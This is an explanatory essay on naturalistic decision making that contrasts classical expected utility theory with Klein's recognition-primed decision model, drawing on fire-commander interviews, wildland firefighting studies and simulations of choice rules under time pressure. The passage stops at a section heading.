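# Naturalistic decision making in emergencies and the limits of classical decision theory

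## What classical decision theory asks of a decision maker

Naturalistic decision making is the study of how experienced people decide in real settings with little time, high stakes and uncertain information. Its researchers have interviewed and observed people such as fire commanders and intensive-care nurses. The field took shape in the late 1980s, largely in opposition to classical decision theory, which holds that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

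The disagreement matters in practice. If experienced people do not decide by comparing options, a machine that lists options may be of little use to them during a fire, and they may benefit more from one that shows the state of the fire. That hypothesis came from an early study of fire commanders. Judging it requires knowing what a full comparison of options would involve.

### Expected utility

An expected utility is a weighted average. An act can lead to several outcomes. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the agent values it, and a probability, a number for how likely it is if the agent performs the act. The agent multiplies the two numbers for each outcome and adds up the products:

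EU(A) = P(o₁) × U(o₁) + P(o₂) × U(o₂) + … + P(oₙ) × U(oₙ)

Here A is the act and o₁ to oₙ are its possible outcomes. The agent calculates this total for every act and chooses the act with the highest one.

Suppose a commander arrives at a house with a fire in the basement. The crew can fight it from inside or stay out and put water through the windows. The better choice depends on whether the fire is still confined to the basement or has spread into the walls. The commander puts the chance that it is confined at 0.7. On a scale from 0 to 10, going inside is worth 10 if the fire is confined and 0 if it is in the walls, since the floor may give way. Staying outside is worth 6 if the fire is confined and 5 if it is in the walls. Going inside then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and staying outside has 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7, so the crew goes in. If the chance is only 0.5,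 the totals are 5 and 5.5, and the crew stays out. Going inside is the better choice only if the chance is above about 0.56, and the commander has little more than smoke to judge whether it is.

The utilities are also harder to supply than they look, because ranking outcomes from best to worst is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the utilities are 10 for staying dry without the umbrella, 5 for carrying it and 0 for getting wet, the walker should take it (5 against 4). If they are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but the walker should leave it at home (4 against 4.4). The decision therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, which are usually measured with gambles. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to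 10 for the best, an outcome is worth 6 to a commander who is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a 0.6 chance of the best outcome and a 0.4 chance of the worst.

### Scoring options on several dimensions

A single number per outcome hides the fact that a result can be good for the occupants and bad for the crew. The multi-attribute procedure deals with this. The decision maker lists the options, scores each on every dimension that matters, gives each dimension a weight, multiplies scores by weights, adds, and picks the highest total. Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, recast a fire in an apartment building in this form. Their five dimensions were the occupants' lives, the risk to firefighters, the spread of the fire, the structure and the use of resources. With illustrative numbers, the two ways of attacking the house fire might come out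 like this:

| Dimension | Weight | Inside attack | Outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving occupants | 0.40 | 9 | 4 |
| Protecting the crew | 0.25 | 4 | 9 |
| Stopping the spread | 0.15 | 7 | 6 |
| Saving the building | 0.15 | 8 | 4 |
| Conserving resources | 0.05 | 5 | 9 |
| Weighted total | | 7.1 | 5.8 |

The inside attack scores higher because its strength on the occupants' lives makes up for its weakness on the crew's safety. If the commander swaps the weights on those two criteria, the outside attack scores higher, 6.55 to 6.35.

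Comparing four options on five dimensions takes 20 scores and 5 weights, or 25 judgements before any calculation. At five seconds each, they take a little over two minutes. The table leaves out uncertainty. To allow for both a confined fire and a fire in the walls, the commander needs two sets of scores for every option, which raises the total to 40 scores, 5 weights and a probability. Those judgements would take nearly four minutes, and the fire would keep changing during that time.

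A computer could do the arithmetic quickly, but someone still has to supply the scores. Klein and colleagues consider the method useful when time pressure is low and the decision maker has little expertise. They give the siting of a nuclear power plant as a case where careful analysis is worthwhile.

### Two ways to shorten the work

Screening means discarding unacceptable options before comparing the rest. A commander who first rejects every plan with an intolerable risk to the crew makes four judgements and, if two plans survive, needs only eight more scores to finish the table. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky described a fuller version called elimination by aspects, in which the decision maker drops every option that fails the most important goal, then does the same for the next goal, until one option is left. Screening this way saves work, but it discards an option that just misses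 one goal, even if it is outstanding on all the others.

Satisficing, a term from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, goes further by dropping the requirement to find the best option. Simon (1978) explained in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* that the decision maker forms an aspiration about how good an option should be, searches, and takes the first option that meets it. When there are several dimensions, the option only has to be good enough on each, so they need no weights. The commander asks five yes-or-no questions about one plan and acts if every answer is yes. Aspirations also change with experience, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than sixty years of work on the idea and still defines it by the search and the aspiration level.

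Neither shortcut explains where the options come from. Screening needs a list to cut down. Satisficing needs only one option at a time, but the result depends heavily on which one comes up first. Simon acknowledged this problem in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the 1955 paper that set out satisficing. Someone selling a house receives offers in some order and takes the first acceptable one. A chess player isn't presented with moves in this way, and Simon wrote that no theory predicted the order in which a player would examine them.

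The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the statistician Leonard Savage's version of the classical theory takes the possible states, outcomes and acts as given, so the formula doesn't help a decision maker find one they have missed. For example, a commander can't use it to evaluate searching the top floor if that option never occurs to them. In an emergency, thinking of the possibilities may well be the larger part of the problem.

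### A standard, a description and a procedure

How much any of this counts against the classical theory depends on what we take the theory's purpose to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* distinguishes between setting a normative standard, describing what people do, and advising them on what they ought to do. It uses arithmetic as an example. Peano's axioms define correct addition, but they don't describe how a child adds, and they would be a poor place to start a lesson.

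Expected utility theory can be read as a standard of consistency, which requires an agent's preferences to fit together. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, ending up with the same item and less money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions, including the absence of such cycles, chooses as if maximising expected utility. The person need not do the calculation, so a commander who has never multiplied a probability by a utility could still meet the standard.

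The theory sometimes fails to describe how people choose, even when they have all the time they want. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people take $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so no assignment of utilities to the amounts fits both choices.

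When time is short, as it is on the fireground, the theory fails as a procedure to follow, and its standard of consistency also runs into difficulty. In principle, a decision maker could keep comparing options until another minute of thought would lose more than it gained. Simon objected that this requires further judgements about what more search would gain and lose, in a situation already too complex to calculate. Savage saw a related problem for the standard of consistency. Strictly applied, it requires a person betting on a remote digit of pi to work the digit out, even if the prize isn't worth the effort. He suspected that no one could build the effort of thinking into the theory without paradox.

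### The Dayton workshop and the study of real settings

In 1985 the US Army Research Institute started a programme to make decision research more useful outside the laboratory. From 25 to 27 September 1989 it sponsored a workshop in Dayton, Ohio, which the psychologist Gary Klein's company organised. More than thirty researchers came from the military, NASA, private firms and universities. The 1993 book *Decision Making in Action* grew out of the meeting and was the field's first common statement.

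In the opening chapter Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly list eight features of the settings they have in mind:

- problems without a clear structure
- uncertain and changing surroundings
- goals that shift or compete
- actions whose results feed into the next action
- time stress
- high stakes
- several people taking part
- an organisation with its own aims and rules

They do not offer the list as a strict definition or expect all eight at full strength in one place. The apartment fire has most of them. The commander sees nothing from the front, then finds through a basement window that the laundry chute is alight, and sends crews to the first and second floors to fight the fire from above. The crews report that the fire has already spread past them, and smoke is now coming from the eaves. The commander calls a second unit, stops fighting the fire and has everyone search room by room. All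 the occupants get out, but the building is gutted. If the commander had scored the options after first looking around the building, the scores would have been out of date by the time the crews reported back.

The definition also includes experience. Klein and colleagues cite a study in which neonatal nurses recognised life-threatening infections in premature babies 24 to 48 hours before laboratory tests could confirm them. Experts do much less well at combining a mass of data into a forecast, and simple formulas tend to beat them at it. Their advantage is in recognising what kind of situation they face, and Klein's recognition-primed decision model builds on that.

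### Beach and Lipshitz against the classical standard

Lee Roy Beach and Raanan Lipshitz make the book's sharpest attack on classical decision theory, calling it an inappropriate standard for evaluating and aiding most human decisions. They accept it as mathematics about an ideal agent, but object that researchers turned it into a rule for everyone and then blamed people for every departure from it.

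Part of the case comes from observing managers, who mostly face one proposal and decide whether to go ahead with it. Executives with training in the classical methods and aids for applying them rarely used the methods, and seldom followed a result when it went against their own judgement. Beach and Lipshitz infer that, for these executives, the drawbacks of the methods outweighed the benefits. Stubbornness could also explain the behaviour, and the observations alone are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

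Classical decision theory models decisions as gambles. But a gambler places a bet and waits, whereas a commander or manager keeps acting to bring about a good outcome. The average payoff over many plays may also mean little for a decision made only once. Beach and Lipshitz cite an experiment by Gideon Keren and Willem Wagenaar with choices such as a 99% chance of $100 or a 50% chance of $250. About 71% of participants chose the gamble with the higher average payoff when they would play it ten times, compared with about 57% when they would play it once.

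These points are weaker than they seem. Some versions of the theory let the probability of an outcome depend on the act, so they can account for control. The experiment concerns average winnings, and someone who values each extra dollar a little less than the last can consistently choose the safe gamble for one play and the risky one for ten.

Their long example is harder to dismiss. On 21 February 1973, a Libyan airliner strayed over the Israeli-occupied Sinai. Israeli intelligence had warned of a plot to blow up a hijacked plane over a city. The airliner lowered its wheels as if to land at an Israeli base, then turned west and flew on despite warning shots. A fighter pilot reported that all the window shades were down. General Motti Hod, who was directing the fighters, became certain that the plane was hostile and had them force it down. Nearly all 113 people aboard died. The crew had been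 lost and had mistaken the Israeli jets for Egyptian ones.

A classical analyst would have Hod weigh the probability of a terrorist attack against that of an innocent mistake. By his own account, his doubts had gone one by one until he had nothing left to weigh, and a single action followed. This account convincingly describes how Hod decided, but it does little to show that he was right to decide that way. A lost crew that believed it was near Cairo would also have turned away from a military base, and an officer who had to estimate the probability of that might have kept it in mind. But he would have had to think of that possibility first, because the formula does not supply the possibilities to be weighed.

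Beach and Lipshitz's argument is strongest on decision aids. They observe that nobody had shown that the classical procedure leads to better results, and they cite simulations in which simpler methods did as well, or better under short deadlines. Their claim about evaluation needs further support, because a person who decides quickly, by recognition, can still deserve criticism for inconsistent preferences or for ignoring evidence.

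### Four kinds of support

If the trouble lies in the procedure, a machine might take over some of it. Four kinds of support differ in how much they leave to the user:

| Support | What it might show at a house fire | What the commander still does |
|---|---|---|
| State information | Temperature and smoke on each floor | Thinks of an action and decides on it |
| Option display | An inside attack, an outside attack and a search, each with its likely result | Chooses among them |
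| Recommendation | "Attack from outside" | Accepts or refuses it |
| Order | "Withdraw the crew" | Carries it out |

Engineers use the term "status display" for a screen that shows state information and "command display" for one that shows a recommendation. A recommendation can look exactly like an order, but procedure lets the user refuse a recommendation and requires the user to follow an order.

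The fireground hypothesis predicts that state information should help an experienced person who recognises what to do once the situation is clear. An option display should hinder that person by sending them back to comparing options. The prediction for a recommendation is less clear, because it spares the user the comparison, but a user who wants to know whether to trust it still has to look at the situation.

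## Fire commanders in 1985: deciding without comparing options

The fireground hypothesis comes from a study that Gary Klein's company carried out for the US Army Research Institute between April and October 1985. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, asked how fire commanders choose what to do when a delay of seconds can mean losing a building or a life. They doubted that anyone could score a full set of options in that time, and expected commanders to save effort by comparing only two. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but it was too cautious, because the officers mostly considered only one option.

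Even finding decisions to study was difficult. According to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's own company, ShadowBox Training, the first fire chief Klein interviewed warned him that the interview would be short, because he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that nobody had written it down.

### The interviews

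Seven of the ten fire departments the researchers approached agreed to take part. The 26 officers (16 chiefs, 4 captains and 6 lieutenants) had served for 12 to 37 years, with an average of 23. They described 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. The researchers asked for incidents that had tested the officer's command, since these seemed most likely to involve hard choices. They also rode along on some calls, but serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on standby.

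Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story. The interviewer then built a timeline and went back over it, asking what the officer could see and hear at each point, what the goal was, which other actions had come to mind and how someone with less experience might have gone wrong. The interviewers first looked for rules, calculation or a weighing of options, and asked about other ways of thinking only when they found none of these, so the order of the questions favoured classical decision theory.

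This interview grew into the critical decision method. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe it as an extension of a job analysis technique that John Flanagan published in 1954, and list paramedics, tank platoon leaders and design engineers among the people interviewed with it. They argue that routine work reveals little about expertise because experts do it without thinking, and that completely new tasks reveal little because experts are novices at them. The method therefore focuses on unusual incidents that the person could still handle through experience.

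The researchers broke each incident down into decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. The officers seldom saw these moments as choices, so the interviewers had to ask what else was possible, then what a novice might have foolishly tried, and sometimes they supplied the alternative themselves. They counted a moment as a decision point if they could find at least two options. They identified 156, or about five per incident.

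### What the officers reported

In most cases the officer had matched the situation to a prototype, a general pattern built from many similar situations. An ordinary house fire, for example, has a familiar layout and a usual method of attack. In the deliberated cases the officer compared two or more options, and in the constructed cases had to invent one for an unfamiliar situation. One fire, at an oil pumping station, lasted a week and counts as three of the 32 incidents, so it has its own column here.

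| How the officer arrived at the action | Pumping station | Other incidents | Total | Took under a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to a prototype | 10 | 117 | 127 | 114 |
| Deliberated | 8 | 10 | 18 | 5 |
| Constructed | 4 | 7 | 11 | 3 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 | 122 |

The officers matched the situation to a prototype in 81% of the decisions and deliberated in just under 12%. In their discussion, Klein and colleagues count 16 deliberated choices instead of 18, which makes little difference. The officers made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute. The published table of times has 132 of these quick decisions instead of 122 because it misprints the pumping station's count as 16, when the column total allows only 6.

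The researchers had expected officers to reason from particular past fires. They found only three cases, and each concerned a single feature of the scene. One chief saw a billboard above a burning apartment building, remembered another that had fallen off a roof, and had the crowd moved back. Officers who had fought hundreds of fires seem to have merged most of them into the prototype.

When commanders did compare options, they did so roughly. One officer, who had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, chose a hand ladder instead of the remains of the staircase because it was safer. Another, dealing with a gas leak, decided against breaking into an empty house because he worried about firefighters' public image. Nobody looked for more options or scored them on several dimensions.

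Five of the ten comparisons outside the pumping station took less than a minute, so officers sometimes have time on a fireground to choose quickly between two options. Lack of time therefore can't fully explain why they made so few comparisons. They also rarely saw a second option worth considering. Still, the researchers rated none of the deliberated choices as coming at a moment of immediate danger to life.

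In its later summary, ShadowBox Training excludes the pumping station incident from its count and reports 117 matches in 134 decisions, or 87%. It attributes most of the exceptions to that incident, but 17 of the 29 came from other incidents. Experienced officers sometimes compared or invented options at more ordinary fires too.

### How a recognition-primed decision works

Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. In this model, a person recognises a situation as typical and takes the typical action for it. If time allows, they first imagine carrying out the action to check whether it would work.

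The process starts with cues, such as the colour of the smoke, the materials of the building or the direction of the wind. An experienced commander matches them to a prototype. The commander then knows which goals are realistic, which cues to watch and what to expect, and a typical action comes to mind. Much of the skill is situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, why, and what will happen next. A commander can't apply a rule such as "if the crew is in danger, get them out" without recognising that the crew is in danger.

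Expectations help the commander notice a mistake. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander aimed the hoses at the source of the smoke. If the water was reaching the heart of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. Firefighters on the roof then reported that part of it felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to someone inexperienced, so he went up to check, and then ordered everyone off. He now believed the fire was larger than he had thought, and probably right below them.

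When there is time, the commander can test the typical action by mental simulation, imagining how it would unfold and then accepting, changing or rejecting it. The leader of a rescue squad did this at a car crash. The doors had jammed, the driver was unconscious, and other firefighters were shouting for the Jaws of Life, a hydraulic tool for prying metal apart. The leader noticed that the crash had almost severed the roof, so he considered pushing it aside and lifting the driver out through the top, which he had heard about but never done. He imagined how to turn the driver, at what angle to lift and where to support the back. He ran through this at least twice before giving the order. It worked, although the driver's legs turned out to be stuck under the dashboard and others had to free them first.

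If the imagined action runs into trouble, the commander changes it. If no change helps, the commander rejects it and considers the next most typical one. Because the commander considers actions one at a time, there is always one ready to carry out if time runs out, whereas a half-finished table of scores would be no use.

The model explains where the first option comes from, which Simon's account of satisficing did not. Klein and colleagues thought that satisficing on several dimensions resembled what their officers did but was too systematic. The officers didn't go down a list of criteria. If they had doubts about an action, they pictured it and looked for difficulties. The study could not establish whether the first action to come to mind is usually a good one. Researchers later tested this with chess players.

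An officer who doesn't compare options at the scene may still know from years of experience how they compare. At one house fire, the commander sent a hose in through the front and never considered going round the back, which might have been faster. When the interviewers raised this, he said that too many people who should know better went in from the back to reduce the risk to their crews. Water from the back would have driven the fire further into the house, though that approach might be right if the house was empty or not worth saving, or if the fire threatened the buildings next door.

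Klein and MacGregor divide the model into three variants. In the automatic variant, the commander recognises the situation and acts at once, like the captain who called a second alarm when the laundry-chute fire spread through the top floor. In the verified variant, the commander imagines the action before taking it but considers no other. In the serial variant, the commander considers several actions one at a time. About ten years after the fireground study, Klein added a step for diagnosing a situation that isn't clear at first. A commander may then weigh several explanations of what is happening, even if the right explanation leads straight to an action. Klein and MacGregor present the model as a description of how people manage to act reasonably, with no guarantee of the best result.

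### The overpass rescue

A rescue in the winter of 1985 shows the serial variant most clearly. A woman had dropped from a highway overpass onto the metal supports of a road sign and lay across them, semi-conscious and face down, high above the road. Two firefighters climbed out without safety ropes and held her by the arms and legs. Their lieutenant had to decide how to secure her.

He first thought of the standard equipment, a harness that snaps on from the front. He imagined turning her over to fit it and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He judged that attaching it from behind would severely strain her back, and tests the next day confirmed this. He then thought of a strap that rescuers also used, but it fastened from the front too, and he could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Finally he remembered the ladder belt, which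 firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It had a single buckle, the crew could put it on her from behind, and a rope could connect it to the firefighters above. He ordered it less than a minute after arriving.

The belt didn't hold the woman because ladder belts are sized to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and she was slender and completely limp. While the crew struggled to add a strap for lifting her, she began to slide off the bar. A second crew had raised a ladder from the road below, so the lieutenant decided to guide her down to them. She slipped through the belt and fell into their arms.

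The crew could have tied a rope around her wrists, which would have been a better and very simple option. The lieutenant realised this only afterwards, because firefighters no longer regarded rope as a main rescue tool.

Mental simulation worked well for the harness but badly for the belt, because he apparently didn't picture how large the belt would be on someone without a coat. It could not help with the rope, which he never thought of, and neither could a classical comparison of the options he did consider. The rescue therefore counts against relying on recognition to produce good options, but it gives little support to comparing options.

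### When no pattern fits

Failing to recognize a situation can also help an officer decide. At three of the 127 decision points in the prototype group, the officer acted because the situation did not match what he expected.

In one of these, about ten years before the interview, a captain took a crew into a house, found flames in a room at the back and put water on them. The fire should have weakened, but it didn't, and the room was unusually hot and quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered the crew out. Within a minute of their leaving, the floor collapsed, and the captain, who was still inside, escaped through a window. The real fire had been in the basement, which is why his water had so little effect.

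The captain credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues suggest that his cue was a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of water, which didn't fit together as they had in his earlier fires. He could tell that his picture of the fire was wrong without knowing where the fire was. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from an old memory of a dramatic event. The interviewers also would not have heard about a captain who pulled a crew out on a vague feeling if the floor had then held.

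At the pumping station the officers had no suitable pattern to begin with. On Christmas Eve an oil tank ruptured and caught fire, sending up a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The wind chill was about −40°F. Fire companies from six small towns had to work together without hydrants and with very little foam. The masks they wore against the cold made it hard to see who was in command. One tank burning around its rim held 96,000 barrels.

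The chiefs debated at length what to do. They rejected sending firefighters up the side of the tank as too dangerous, and tried to spray foam onto the rim from a ladder truck on the highway. The truck was too far away and the wind broke up the foam. They had special pipes made to hook over the edge of the tank, but these also failed. They struggled for two days and spent a third just planning. One recalled that "our heads were like stone". Two specialists with experience of such fires eventually arrived and saw at once what to do. Containing the fire took a week.

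At the pumping station, the officers deliberated or constructed 12 of their 22 choices, compared with 17 of 134 at the other incidents. Klein and colleagues write that the officers deliberated over roughly 59% of their choices there, but the paper's table lists only 8 of 22, or 36%. Either share is far higher than at the other incidents, which fits the idea that experts compare options when they have no prototype. However, the officers at the pumping station also decided in groups and often had hours to do it. A group has to discuss its options even when its members recognise the situation, as Klein and colleagues partly acknowledge, so it is unclear how much inexperience contributed.

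### How much the interviews can prove

The findings depend on what the officers remembered. Nineteen of the 32 incidents had happened within the past year, but eleven were more than three years old. When asked how long a decision took, officers often answered "immediately", which the researchers recorded as less than a minute. These estimates cover only the choice of an action and leave out the time spent working out what was going on, which Klein and colleagues concede was in many cases the most important part.

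The definition of a decision point probably raised the share of choices made without a comparison, because an officer could hardly have weighed an alternative at the time if an interviewer had to suggest it later. The selection of incidents worked in the opposite direction, since the researchers had asked for difficult ones, where they expected the most deliberation. Nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out, so the 81% is better read as "most" than as an exact share.

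The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't report accurately on the mental processes behind their own behaviour, which casts doubt on interviews about how people think. Klein and colleagues reply that they asked officers to recreate what they had seen, heard and thought at a particular moment, rather than simply asking why they had acted. They add that when interviewers suggested other options, the officers insisted that they had not considered them.

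This is a good answer to the suspicion that the officers said what the interviewers wanted to hear, especially as the interviewers had expected comparisons. It answers Nisbett and Wilson less well, because people can be sincere about a mental process they cannot observe. An officer can probably be trusted to remember that no second option came to mind. But he could not have noticed himself matching the scene to a stored prototype, so that claim rests more on the researchers' interpretation.

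The researchers also did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way. Coding a single incident took three to seven hours, and they settled for having colleagues read and question each account.

The study did not score whether the decisions were correct, and some clearly were not. One chief, fighting a fire in an old mansion converted into apartments, believed that his crews had almost put it out and went up to the second floor to supervise. But the fire was spreading down inside a wall, and it came back up the only staircase. The firefighters escaped through the windows, and the building could not be saved. The researchers found no sign that the chief had worried about alternatives, and they attribute his mistake to a lack of information. That may be right, but a chief who had kept a second explanation in mind might have sent someone to check it.

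Klein and colleagues present the interviews as a source of hypotheses and say they do not regard them as firm evidence for the model.

### Forest fires and helmet cameras

Later studies could correct some of these weaknesses. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) describes the management of a group of forest fires that burned for a month and took 4,000 people to fight. Two observers lived with the commanders for eight days. They and their colleagues examined 110 decision points from 17 commanders with a median of 24 years' experience.

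This time the researchers coded separately how each commander had understood the situation and how he had chosen the action. Two coders working independently on 18 of the decision points agreed on 94% of the codes for choosing an action, and in 89% of cases on whether the commander had understood the situation by recognition. The sample is small, but this agreement suggests that coders can apply the categories consistently. The study did less to solve the problem of memory. The researchers asked about only five of the 110 decisions as they happened, and about more than half of them three or five months later.

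The commanders relied on recognition for both the situation and the action in 51% of cases, and they compared options in 45%. Taynor and colleagues point out that the 1985 coding would also have counted a decision as recognition if the commander compared several explanations of the situation but then chose an action without comparing options. This difference in coding explains little of the gap. Applying the 1985 coding to their forest-fire data raises the share only from 51% to about 55%, still far below 81%.

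The setting probably matters more, as the researchers had predicted. Forest fires put less time pressure on most decisions, and the median decision took between five minutes and an hour. The commanders also had to coordinate with many more people. They compared options less often on matters within their own jobs, such as where to dig a fire line (38% of cases), than on organisational matters, such as negotiating with other teams (61%). The researchers attribute this to the commanders' greater experience in their own jobs, although organisational questions may just need more discussion.

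One commander used both ways of deciding during a single escape. He was leading 80 people in steep country when observers reported smoke below them, and he ordered everyone down to a creek. Once there, he noticed the resting crews looking around nervously and, without any deliberation, immediately had them clear the brush. The work kept them busy and made room for their fire shelters in case they needed them.

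His next decision took several minutes. The cliff above them had nothing on it that could burn, so it protected them on one side, but burning logs could roll off the top. He sent a scout downstream, compared staying with moving, and moved everyone to a safer spot. Later, when they were out of danger, he compared two routes back to camp. The same expert could act on recognition or compare options, depending on the situation and how much time he had.

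Experience itself seems to affect how commanders decide. Taynor and colleagues summarise a 1987 study by Klein's group in which less experienced fire commanders deliberated over options more than experts did. Commanders in that study deliberated more often about what was happening than about what to do, which supports the model's emphasis on understanding the situation. The study is also better evidence about inexperience than the pumping station case.

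Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) relied less on memory, using helmet-camera footage of UK incident commanders at 33 incidents, from minor calls to major road accidents. The researchers also played the footage back to the commanders to help them recall what they had been thinking. Coders divided the footage into assessing the situation, forming a plan and carrying it out. Official guidance at the time was that commanders should take these steps in that order, but in practice they tended to go straight from assessing the situation to acting.

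The video is strong evidence that commanders often act without a distinct planning stage. But it doesn't record their thoughts, so it would miss a silent five-second comparison. It therefore supports the finding that commanders rarely compare options at length, but doesn't establish whether matching the situation to a prototype explains why.

The findings on intuition have influenced British practice. The NFCC, which represents the UK's fire chiefs, now tells services that the first commanders at a life-threatening incident tend to decide intuitively, and it asks commanders to apply a check it calls "decision controls". Checking a single action this way is closer to mental simulation than to comparing options.

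### The hypothesis about decision aids

At the end of their report, Klein and colleagues hypothesize that people under time pressure will either ignore machine aids that offer options or perform worse with them, but will perform better with aids that support situation awareness. They add that the effect may depend on the user's experience and style of thinking.

None of the officers had used an aid of either kind, so this was a prediction from the model. The mansion fire and the laundry-chute fire both support it. Each commander made a poor start because he didn't know where the fire had spread, and each changed his plan quickly once he did. A display of temperatures on every floor and inside the walls might have saved several minutes, while they already knew anything they could have learned from a list of ways to attack a fire.

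The overpass rescue, however, suggests that showing experts options could sometimes help. The lieutenant understood the situation but hadn't thought of using a rope. A short list of rescue methods might have given him the idea, if he could have read it in a few seconds. The model describes experts as considering options one at a time, which is compatible with an option coming from a screen. The user could imagine carrying out that option, then accept or reject it without comparing it with the rest of the list. So even if experts rarely compare options, showing them options won't necessarily do harm.

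The hypothesis also assumes that the user will know what to do once the situation is clear. Most of the officers in the study did, but the chiefs at the pumping station did not. Dials there showed them the level of oil in each burning tank, but they still had to wait for someone who knew how to put the fire out.

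## What skipping the comparison costs: simulated choices and chess games

Fire commanders rarely compare options, but that doesn't show they are right not to. The 1985 interviews did not score the decisions, and nobody can rerun a fire to find out whether three more minutes of thought would have saved the building. To measure what people lose by acting on their first workable idea, researchers have used computer simulations and chess, where they can grade each choice and know how long it took.

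### When another minute of thought pays

Comparing options is worthwhile as long as the expected improvement in the choice exceeds the loss from delay. In an invented example, a commander has a plan with a 0.80 chance of success if the crew starts now. Three minutes of comparing options would turn up a plan that would have a 0.88 chance if started now, but the fire is growing, and each minute of delay lowers the chance of success by 0.04. By then, the second plan's chance would be 0.88 − 3 × 0.04 = 0.76, so the commander does better to start the first plan immediately.

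The comparison takes three minutes and gains 0.08, so it breaks even when each minute of delay loses 0.08 ÷ 3, or about 0.027. At a slower fire, where each minute loses only 0.01, the commander who compares ends up at 0.85 and should take the three minutes. A machine that made the same comparison in ten seconds would be worth using even at the fast fire.

The commander can also stop partway. Suppose the first minute of thought adds 0.05, the second 0.02 and the third 0.01. At the fast fire, the commander reaches 0.81 by stopping after one minute, 0.79 after two and 0.76 after three. Thinking for one minute is better than acting at once or finishing the comparison, provided the commander has a usable plan by then.

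*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), a thesis on how people and machines should ration their thinking, defines the value of a computation as how much it is expected to increase the values of the available actions. It adds that an action's value can depend on later thinking. For example, a chess player short of time may pass over a complicated move because she doubts she can work out what follows.

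The example's weak point is its assumption that the commander already knows what three minutes of thought would find. This problem comes up again below because much of the theoretical dispute depends on it.

### Choice rules cut off by a deadline

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), the report behind their 1988 journal article, Payne, Bettman and Johnson simulated how different choice rules perform when time is limited. They broke ten rules down into elementary operations, such as reading a score, adding two scores or eliminating an option, and assumed that every operation takes the same time. They then applied each rule to thousands of random problems with 2, 5 or 8 options and as many dimensions. The rules had either no time limit or a limit of 150, 100 or 50 operations.

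The benchmark was the full weighted comparison, the procedure used in the scoring table for the house fire. A rule scores 1 if it does as well as that comparison does without a deadline, and 0 if it does no better than picking at random. The scores in this table are averages over four kinds of problem. The weights were either similar or very unequal, and the options either could or could not include one that was inferior in every respect.

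| Rule | 150 operations | 100 operations | 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighted comparison | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Add up the scores, ignoring the weights | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Take the best option on the most important dimension (lexicographic rule) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Elimination down to three options, then weighted comparison | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
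| Satisficing | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The full comparison works best under a mild deadline but does very poorly under a severe one. With eight options and eight dimensions, it needs about 400 operations, or 50 per option. A limit of 50 leaves time to score only one option, which is then chosen because there is no other score to compare it with. Elimination by aspects checks every option on the most important dimension first, so its performance drops much less. The lexicographic rule does particularly well when one dimension far outweighs the rest. In those problems, it scored 0.90 with 100 operations, against about 0.80 for the full comparison.

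Payne and colleagues conclude that under severe time pressure, a quick look at every option is better than a thorough look at some of them. That seems to count against the way fire commanders decide, which is to consider one option at a time. Satisficing, the rule closest to what they do, ranked last or nearly last at every time limit, and was barely better than chance when no option was inferior in every respect.

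But the simulated satisficer had two handicaps that a commander doesn't have. Its standards were fixed, whereas Simon expected people to lower theirs when good options are scarce. Scores ran from 0 to 1,000, and in a pilot run satisficing worked best with a minimum of 300 on every dimension. A random option has a 70% chance of meeting that minimum on any one dimension, but only about a 6% chance of meeting it on all eight. With eight such options, the satisficer rejects them all about 62% of the time and then has to pick at random.

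The other, more important handicap is that the options came up in random order, so the first was on average no better than the last. An experienced commander's first idea draws on hundreds of earlier fires. The simulation shows that taking the first acceptable option is a poor policy for someone whose ideas come in random order, but it does not measure how good an expert's first idea is.

A deadline is also an odd model of a fire, since delay does no harm before the deadline and makes any choice worthless after it. *When time is money*, a later study with simulations and experiments, penalized every delay. The lexicographic rule again did very well, and its user only has to know which dimension matters most.

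### Students against the clock

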